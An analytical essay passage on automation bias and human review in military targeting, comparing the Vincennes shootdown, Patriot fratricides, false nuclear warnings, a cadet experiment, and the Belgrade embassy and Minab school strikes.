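The mistake about the code, which an aircraft's transponder sends by radio when queried, came partly from the equipment. The operator responsible for identifying aircraft selected the airliner on the screen as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the device kept reading codes from the area around the airport because an operator had to adjust its range by hand. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, with the weather carrying its signal unusually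 far. The operator reported a possible F-14, and another crew member labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens shared by the captain and senior officers.

The equipment had the right altitude, but officers could read it only on a small text display at their own consoles, not on the shared screens. Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer who passed on air reports began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting by the end. The petty officer's display would have shown a steady climb, as would that of the officer who advised the captain on air threats. The adviser passed on the report without checking it, and later said of the people who made it, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on this advice.

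Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how trained people could misread a number in front of them. They suggested "scenario fulfillment": once the petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, his mind could reject figures that did not fit. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have read out the aircraft's distance, which really was falling, and others may have mistaken it for the altitude.

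The crew's memories were no more reliable than their reports. The radar did record an altitude of 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the aircraft fell. The Pentagon at first repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to choose between the crew of a nearby frigate, who remembered a climb, and several witnesses on the *Vincennes*, who agreed on a mistaken account.

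### Whether the crew rejected a correct identification

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew did not seem to recognise this. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites them but goes further, presenting the shootdown as a harmful case of relying too little on a machine, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, gives the opposite account, in which Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much.

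Both accounts conflict with the US Department of Defense inquiry, which found that Aegis did not identify types of aircraft. Crowe wrote that it "was never advertised as being capable" of doing so, and that the decision remained a human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. An operator first entered the airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew also added the label "F-14".

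Kahn and colleagues are right that the system held sounder information than the crew used. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But people can't reject an output they haven't seen, and there is little evidence that the senior officers looked at the altitude. Investigators could not recover the data that would have shown what the captain and his two main advisers called up on their consoles. The clearest rejection on record is of a colleague's opinion. One officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain it might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, and the engagement went on.

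The case therefore fits neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion very well. The operator who believed the stray transponder code did trust a misleading machine, but the senior officers trusted a shouting colleague over a display they could have read in a second or two.

Even a correct reading might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought this unlikely. The first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. In Crowe's view, the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way as an F-14, since it was approaching from a military airfield and not answering warnings.

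The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, provides a partial test of Crowe's argument. At least two of its crew took the aircraft for an airliner carrying pilgrims, and its captain judged the aircraft no threat. They relied on a transponder code and a climbing altitude, much as the *Vincennes* could have done. However, the aircraft was not heading for the *Sides*, and the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, so a mistake by its captain would have put his ship in less danger.

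Experience had also led American crews to underestimate how common airliners were. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor who had heard these exchanges would reasonably expect a challenged aircraft to be military. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region each week, and the ships had little reason to challenge them. The identification operator did check the airline timetable when the aircraft first appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

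Some of these problems had simple fixes. Fogarty recommended letting the shared screens show altitude and making the code reader follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and to separate crucial information from the rest. These proposals support the argument in *Machine Failing* that the *Vincennes* shootdown was a failure of software development as well as of the crew.

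Fogarty and Crist also called for research on how stress affects the crews of such ships. The Navy later ran the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which studied how air-defence teams work when they are short of time and unsure what they are seeing. It developed training and a prototype display that set out the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat. On the *Vincennes*, such a display would have shown the captain the aircraft's steady climb beside the reported F-14 code, but it would not have removed the false code or given him more time.

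### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had the opposite problem, because their machine did classify targets and they accepted its mistaken classifications. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the track electronically, got no reply and fired.

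The symbol was wrong because programmers had based the system's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles that exist worldwide. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change.

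Each thing that could have corrected the symbol also failed:

- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave its crew no warning. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shootdown.
- The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew had little idea what else was in the sky.
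- The crew's training had covered generic threats. It had not focused on recognising false alarms.

The crew queried the track's transponder and got no reply, but this did almost nothing to check the computer's classification. The system had already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US investigation found the crew that shot down the jet had acted within its procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but counted those rules among the causes, so stricter compliance would not have prevented the mistake.

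A second opinion is of little help if the person giving it sees the same false track. On 2 April a battery near Karbala took a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of accidents involving automated systems, describes Central Command's findings. This time the battery notified the centre that coordinated air defences, but the centre also designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.

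These errors were extremely rare per flight, according to figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000. It also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed at least eight. If only those missiles and the aircraft it shot down are counted, two of the 11 targets it engaged were friendly.

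The Army had prepared for a war with heavy missile attacks, in which two mistaken engagements would have been a much smaller share of the total. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, they would have been about 0.2% of engagements rather than 18%. The Defense Science Board noted that a largely automatic system, with operators who trusted its software, suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. An operator who had learned to trust Patriot against mass attacks would have needed to trust it much less in 2003, and nothing on the screen would have shown this.

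Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems offer similar modes, from manual identification to fully automatic firing. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy prefers sailors to make decisions and assigns several of them to identify each track. But in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring human approval does not ensure that the human has better information than the machine.

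The Navy's preference for people did not remove the dangerous assumption about silent transponders either. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, warned that identification equipment might malfunction. It still told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, better identification equipment and better links to other air-defence systems. The equipment and links matter at least as much as the control. More control would have given the crew that shot down the Tornado a better chance to wait, but it would not have helped them identify the aircraft.

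### False warnings of nuclear attack

People caught the false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a Soviet missile attack. The Government Accountability Office explained in 1981 that somebody had accidentally put test data into the live warning system. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that staff recognised and corrected the mistake in three minutes.

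The warning still reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, he was woken with the news and was about to telephone the president when word came that the alarm was false. The duty staff could dismiss the warning without knowing why the computer was wrong. Finding the exact cause took much longer, and NORAD (1980) describes four months of testing and analysis.

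In 1980 the same fault produced three false warnings within ten days. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, traces all three to one component of NORAD's computer system:

- On 28 May a warning lasted six seconds, and staff recognised it immediately.
- On 3 June a warning lasted about half an hour. Programmers then changed the software so that it would detect a repeat of the fault.
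- On 6 June the fault returned, and the new software did not immediately identify it.

The source was a faulty 46-cent chip. On 3 June the number of incoming missiles on the screens jumped from 2 to 0 and then to 200, which helped operators see that something was wrong, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*. A fault that displayed a steady, believable number would have been much harder to spot. GAO (1985) also blamed lax test procedures, so NORAD's staff were catching mistakes that better testing might have prevented.

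On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that the United States would hardly have started a nuclear war with five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered as missile exhaust. The public account depends heavily on Petrov's own recollection, which could be mistaken even if honest. Honest witnesses on the *Vincennes* remembered an altitude that the radar recorded only after the attack.

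The officers who handled these warnings had several advantages over the Patriot crew. The American faults were inside NORAD's computers, so officers could still check the warnings against the satellites and radars that fed those computers, and Petrov could check his against ground radars. The reported attacks also looked odd, either because the numbers changed erratically or because there were so few missiles. Waiting was less dangerous too. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an officer could spend a few minutes checking and still have time to respond, whereas a Patriot crew that waited a minute might have died if the anti-radiation missile was real.

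These successes are weaker evidence for human judgement than they seem. Every known false warning of nuclear attack ended without a war, but if leaders had believed one, the resulting war might have left nobody to investigate the mistake. Three or four successes would also be quite likely even if people failed fairly often. If staff had a 20% chance of believing each false warning, they would dismiss five in a row about a third of the time.

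### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can count successes as well as failures. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants used the wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice and could change their answer.

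People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely than others to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. A short introduction to AI could therefore make staff officers trust it more without making them much better at judging when they should. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent.

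*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at the picture. In the five easier rounds, all three features were visible enough to work out the answer. In the harder rounds, something completely covered one of them.

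In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant answered. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether its testing and training had been extensive or were still under way, and whether its advice was right. The main results cover the easier rounds with an AI adviser.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
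| Did not change their answer after right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice, when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. They did so in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the public, but these figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public nearly one time in five. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

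The figures for rejecting right advice need more caution because the researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it after receiving right advice would therefore count as rejecting that advice. Advice was right in about half the trials, so if the 44% share counted only real rejections, cadets would have turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice, even though they had answered 77% of the practice questions correctly.

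A fairer measure would count only the trials in which right advice contradicted a wrong answer. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets refused to switch in about half of those trials and the public in about four-fifths. These estimates are rough, because time pressure probably made people less accurate than in practice, but they suggest that cadets may have been better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. The published totals of 44% and 45% would not show this difference.

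Why the cadets did better is less clear. They knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. However, the cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored only 52% in practice, about the same as tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores partly corrects for this. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later. They acknowledge that they cannot prove military training made the difference.

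The cadets also switched their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). The public switched at almost the same rate in both conditions. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is usually sensible, but in this experiment the description of the testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A unit could similarly trust a well-tested detector too much after the weather or the enemy's camouflage had changed.

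The cadets switched about as often with an AI adviser (6.5% of cases) as with a human one (6.1%), and chance could easily explain the difference. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to accept advice from a trusted source. The captain of the *Vincennes* and his adviser accepted bad information from people, so training that warned officers only about machines would not have addressed the problem.

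Several features of the experiment make it hard to apply these rates to a headquarters:

- The participants were cadets, most of them about 22, who had yet to command soldiers. Of the 529 invited, 45% took part, for a small bonus in their course marks.
- Each worked alone on a simple puzzle with visible evidence. A targeting team may have to judge who lives in a building from dozens of reports.
- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven usually sees the software's yellow box first.
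- The advice was wrong about half the time. Earlier research cited in the study found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently accurate, which is how armed forces hope that their aids will perform.
- Nobody could fail to act because the machine stayed silent, so the experiment did not test missed alerts.

Most of these differences would probably make real operators worse at catching errors than the cadets were, especially after months of good performance by the software. Experience and knowledge of the local area could make them better. Testers would get a better estimate by planting errors in a target list, as already suggested for testing the sceptics' predictions, especially if they also hid some genuine alerts.

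### What independent evidence is worth

The experiment measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could check the advice against the picture, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had no such picture. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this difference could matter.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each approve all 900 sound proposals. One reviewer has independent evidence, such as a new image or a report from someone near the site, and catches 80 of the errors. The other reads the same faulty record that the system used and catches 20, mostly where the record contradicts itself.

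| Review | Errors caught | Errors left | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Same record | 20 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Independent evidence | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |

The reviewer with independent evidence leaves a quarter as many errors as the other, although in both cases a military spokesperson could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every target.

Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for adding evidence. Suppose each extra person who reads the same record catches 20% of the remaining errors. It would take eight of them to do better than the one reviewer with independent evidence. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes each new reader notices something the others missed. If the record is complete, consistent and wrong, all eight may approve it. On the *Vincennes*, there were three people in the chain from the radar to the firing key, but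 the captain and his adviser were both relying on what a petty officer called out.

Independent evidence takes time to collect, and a headquarters that receives 1,000 proposals may be unable to get it for all of them. Suppose it gets this evidence for 250 and reviews the other 750 from the original record. If it picks the 250 at random, it will catch 35 of the 100 errors. If it can predict errors well enough to include half of them in the 250, it will catch 50. This supports the Joint Chiefs' advice to concentrate vetting on targets that analysts are likely to mischaracterise, provided that someone can identify those targets.

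A real reviewer will also reject some sound proposals. If the reviewer with independent evidence wrongly rejects 5% of them, 45 genuine targets are missed. That may be acceptable for a list of buildings, but it would not be for a battery facing incoming missiles, which is one reason the Army taught Patriot crews to fire quickly.

Reviewers can find it difficult to tell whether evidence is independent. A reviewer may compare two databases and find that they agree, without knowing that one copied its entry from the other years ago. A new satellite image could show that a building has changed since then, but only if the reviewer knows to ask for one.

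## Do AI systems correct faulty intelligence or pass it on?

In the spring of 1999, American staff checked the coordinates of a target in Belgrade against a database, but the check missed the error because an analyst had entered the same mistaken location into the database. On the night of 7 May, a B-2 bomber struck the building, which was the Chinese embassy, and killed three Chinese journalists. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. American records still listed the school as a naval facility.

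Planners of the 1999 Belgrade strike worked without AI, while planners of the 2026 Minab strike had the Maven Smart System. Comparing the two strikes gives a rough idea of what happens to a false record with and without AI, but the evidence is uneven. The CIA's director and the deputy secretary of defense publicly explained the Belgrade strike to Congress within 11 weeks. The Pentagon has not released its report on Minab, and almost everything known about its findings comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

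### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The bomber's intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav war effort. The *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), by George Tenet, then director of the CIA, describes how the mistake happened. The CIA had a street address for the headquarters, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bomber needed coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer looked for the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the headquarters or the Chinese embassy's location at the time.

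The officer therefore estimated the position by "intersection" and "resection", methods soldiers learn for locating distant points from known ones. They give only an approximate position and are unsuitable for aiming bombs. The officer mistakenly picked the embassy, which was about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

A no-strike check should also have caught this error. Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the location. All the databases that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away, so the assessment of likely harm to civilians found nothing sensitive in the area. Satellite images of the building showed no flag or seal. The no-strike check relied on records that the agencies had little reason to keep current. Tenet explained that agencies compile these databases to catalogue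 targets, and embassies get little attention because they are not targets.

The correct address was available elsewhere. American officials had visited the embassy at its new site, some intelligence employees knew where it was, and a 1997 report gave the address. But nobody had copied it into a database or consulted the people who knew it.

Reviewers at three CIA meetings did not ask how the officer had located the target. The file contained no warning about the method, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff took the location as established. Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that senior officers did not normally question a target's location when approving it. He believed they would have done so if the file had named the method.

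One intelligence officer did have doubts, having heard of the target by chance and remembered seeing a few years earlier that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May the officer telephoned the task force in Naples that was running the campaign. That evening the officer found information that supported the doubt, but left for a training course without passing it on. The officer returned on 7 May and learned that the strike was planned for that night. The first contact in Naples was unavailable, and a second said the aircraft was already on its way. The officer tried to explain the problem, but staff in Europe later said they had understood that the building was a legitimate target even if it was not the headquarters. Nobody took the matter to a senior manager who could have stopped the strike.

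The officer never suspected that the building was an embassy. A clear message that the location was in doubt might still have saved it, but there was no procedure for sending one.

The Belgrade embassy bombing was not typical of targeting in 1999. The embassy was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), and the agency had no guidelines for the job. Hamre said that of more than 900 targets struck, this was the only one that staff had misidentified while preparing the target file. However, the Pentagon did not yet know the cause of 14 other cases of unintended damage. Reviewers outside the CIA, who also checked other targets, missed the mistake too.

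### The school at Minab

The fullest account of the Minab strike is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. However, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in May that preliminary findings "correlated" the strike with American forces, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

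Casualty figures differ. Bloomberg reported more than 150 people killed, at least 123 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded in an assessment it last updated on 8 October. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

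The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, which was still in use next to it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

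At least one American analyst noticed and wrote a remark about it in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report. The remark never reached commanders because the analyst entered it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target-development database. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database.

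NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that The New York Times found targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But commercial images from early 2019, seven years before the strike, already showed the football pitch. The official images may have been older than reported or less sharp, or the people looking at them may not have recognised a school. A newer picture would have solved the first two problems, but people might still not have recognised the school.

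In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. CNN's sources said Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

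Officials also described warnings that people did see. CNN reported in July, citing three sources, that messages in the system for developing targets had indicated that some of the intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. According to a Greek account of the report, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a senior officer had to approve adding a site with such a warning to the strike list. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of the sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

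Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten members to one, and no one from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory, but Bloomberg's sources said they had become routine in recent years. The reviews include mapping a target's civilian surroundings, so they had a better chance of finding a school than rereading the target file did. The sources did not know whether a review would have been enough. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that current and former officials said the policies Hegseth abandoned would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties in general, a broader claim that is harder to test.

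It is also unclear whether anyone requested target vetting, the optional check on the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

### MIDB and MARS

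The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, each potential target has an identifying "basic encyclopedia" number, and one agency is responsible for keeping the information under that number current. For Minab, this was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person familiar with the process. The volume of targets may have overwhelmed the analysts.

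With manual entry, a correction reaches the database only if somebody notices the change, knows whose job it is to record it and persuades that person to do so. The analyst in 2019 did notice the change. Minab was an extreme result of a common problem. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, The Decoder reports, and in the mid-2010s some of the American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

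The DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, short for Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System. The replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing weaknesses in the system by 2020. A database that takes in information automatically could have prevented the Minab error only if its sources had included the tool containing the analyst's remark. The software would also have needed to recognise that a comment about new walls cast doubt on the label "naval facility". Language models in 2026 can easily make that inference. Connecting the systems is harder, because several agencies must agree on access, formats and who may change an entry.

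Agencies neglected the records before any of this software existed. In 1999 Tenet told Congress that they gave database work a low priority and often cut it first when money was short, and that the people who did it found it unrewarding. The agencies responded with a faster procedure for critical updates and a rule that staff must report when embassies move. These measures addressed the mistake that had just happened. The rule would not have alerted anyone in Washington to a school opening in a former barracks, because it covered only embassies.

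Minab's naval base was also a low priority before the war. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. A reprint of the same report, the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, explains that when DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify the target with information from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. This required a separate check on each old target just when many of them were needed at once.

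### What the officials, the sources and Palantir say

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why staff expected this. If the account is right, this was automation bias caused by a missing alert. The officials described the overreliance as one of several causes, along with the old intelligence, the compressed schedule and the cuts to the civilian-harm teams.

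Other sources blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that analysts had failed to recognise changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. An internet search could have prevented the strike, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. On this view, AI would have been less likely than people to make the mistake because it can take in far more information. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list long before Maven, given decades of American planning for a war with Iran.

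Albergotti's account also suggests why the available software may not have helped. The military has computer-vision tools that compare satellite images of a site pixel by pixel, but staff would normally use them on a fixed target only after a human reviewer noticed something odd. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect the Minab building, so they were likely to miss the change that the software was best suited to find.

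Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. But they added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

Most of these accounts can be true at once. People created the false record and failed to correct it, Maven carried it into the plan, and some users assumed the software had checked it. Palantir's statement is consistent with the officials' account, because software that isn't meant to detect bad intelligence will pass it on even when it works as intended. The disagreement is over who should have checked the record.

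The evidence is strongest for human error in the database. Several news organisations reported it independently, and anyone can see from commercial satellite images that the record was wrong. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much rests on unnamed officials in a single investigation. Those officials were closer to the inquiry than the sources Albergotti quoted in March, but the public can't check how many staff trusted it too much or whether any of them handled the Minab file. Palantir has a commercial interest in its version, and officials may prefer to blame a machine or junior analysts instead of senior commanders.

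CNN's account is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of misplaced trust. If the system warned that the intelligence was old, the staff who expected a warning were at least partly right, and the decisive error was to proceed regardless. The warnings may have appeared in a database and never reached people who worked only in Maven, or senior officers may have seen them when their staff did not. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the alerts as part of the Pentagon's "target-development platform" but doesn't name the software. Knowing which system it was would help show whether the fault lay in the software's design, because an alert was missing, or with commanders who ignored one.

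A United Nations fact-finding mission focused less on the software than on the United States, which it said had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It said this failure went beyond negligence and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The White House rejected the finding. Just Security argues that a mistake without intent would probably not meet the international standard for prosecution, but its analysis predates CNN's report that commanders had bypassed warnings.

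### What AI changed

AI does not seem to have created the false record. As far as the public evidence shows, it affected the pace of the work, the number of targets and the confidence of some users.

More time would not necessarily have saved the school. Analysts reviewed the building several times in the years before the war, without time pressure, and did not change its record. The 1999 embassy strike went ahead after weeks of preparation, three meetings at one agency and reviews at two headquarters. Maven also mainly shortened the preparation of target lists, which includes assessing how each target fits the aims of the operation. That is closer to validation than to vetting, so people doing the work more slowly might have considered only whether a naval base was worth striking.

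Still, a slow process gives people more opportunity to catch errors by chance. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had heard of it by accident, had three days to raise the alarm, and nearly succeeded. An officer in 2026 would have had to come across one target among more than 1,000. Someone who assembles a list by hand also has to open each file, and may notice that the latest photograph is seven years old. Removing this routine work also removes such unplanned checks, though nobody has shown that one would have caught the error at Minab.

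Scale has a more predictable effect. The 1999 campaign struck about 900 targets in 78 days and, by Hamre's count, had one misidentification of this type. At the same error rate, a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day should expect roughly one such mistake every day. Because this estimate is based on a single event, the true rate in 1999 could have been anywhere from about one in 36,000 to one in 160, or between almost zero and six expected mistakes per 1,000 targets.

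One such error among the first 1,000 targets, if there was only one, is about what one would expect from the 1999 record, so Minab is not evidence that AI made each target either more or less likely to be wrong. The stronger objection to the faster process is that mistakes come more often, while the number of people who can investigate them stays the same or, as with the civilian-harm team, falls.

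Both cases involved misplaced trust. Tenet blamed a "mistaken assumption" that the information in the databases was bound to be accurate, and each group of reviewers in 1999 believed that an earlier one had established the location. The belief that the software was actively looking for errors seems to be new at Minab. Someone who trusts a database may still think to check its age, but has less reason to if they believe the system has already done so. Just Security warns that Maven may have given the old label a "false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible, and The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, says that confidence in the military label stayed high through every stage of review. But confidence was also high in 1999, when the reviewers had only a paper file and a database.

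True information was lost in almost the same way in both cases. Somebody in the government knew, or had written down, a fact that would have stopped the strike, but the people preparing the target did not look where it was. The later reviewers worked from the same faulty record as the people whose work they were checking.

### Automated checks for stale intelligence

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Bloomberg quoted one person familiar with the work as saying that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The public does not know how many targets the software has examined, how many of the anomalies were real errors or how many errors it missed, so outsiders cannot calculate its precision or the share of bad records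 it finds.

The addition shows that such a check was feasible within months, but not that Palantir had agreed to provide one before the war.

Whether the new functions would have caught the Minab error depends on which data they can access. If they examine only the intelligence already attached to a target, they might detect that the images are old, but they could not find a remark in an unconnected tool. The two strikes suggest that no single check is enough. According to The Decoder, some targeting specialists want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

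| Check | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag target records that are years old | No: the target file was new | Yes, and CNN's sources say a system did so |
| Compare old and new satellite images | Probably not: nothing visible marked the building as an embassy | Probably: new walls, entrances and a playground |
| Search public maps and listings | Perhaps: some maps had the embassy's new site, others did not | Yes: the school appeared in public listings |
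| Search all intelligence reports on the area | Probably: a 1997 report had the embassy's address | Yes: the analyst's 2019 remark |
| Ask how staff located the target | Yes | No: the location was right and the label was wrong |

The age of a target record is only a crude sign that it is out of date. In an invented example, a headquarters has 1,000 proposed targets, ten of which have become civilian sites. One alert flags every record not updated for five years, and another flags only buildings whose appearance has changed since the last update. Rechecking a target properly takes two hours. The difference between the alerts is realistic if old records are as common as they were in Syria.

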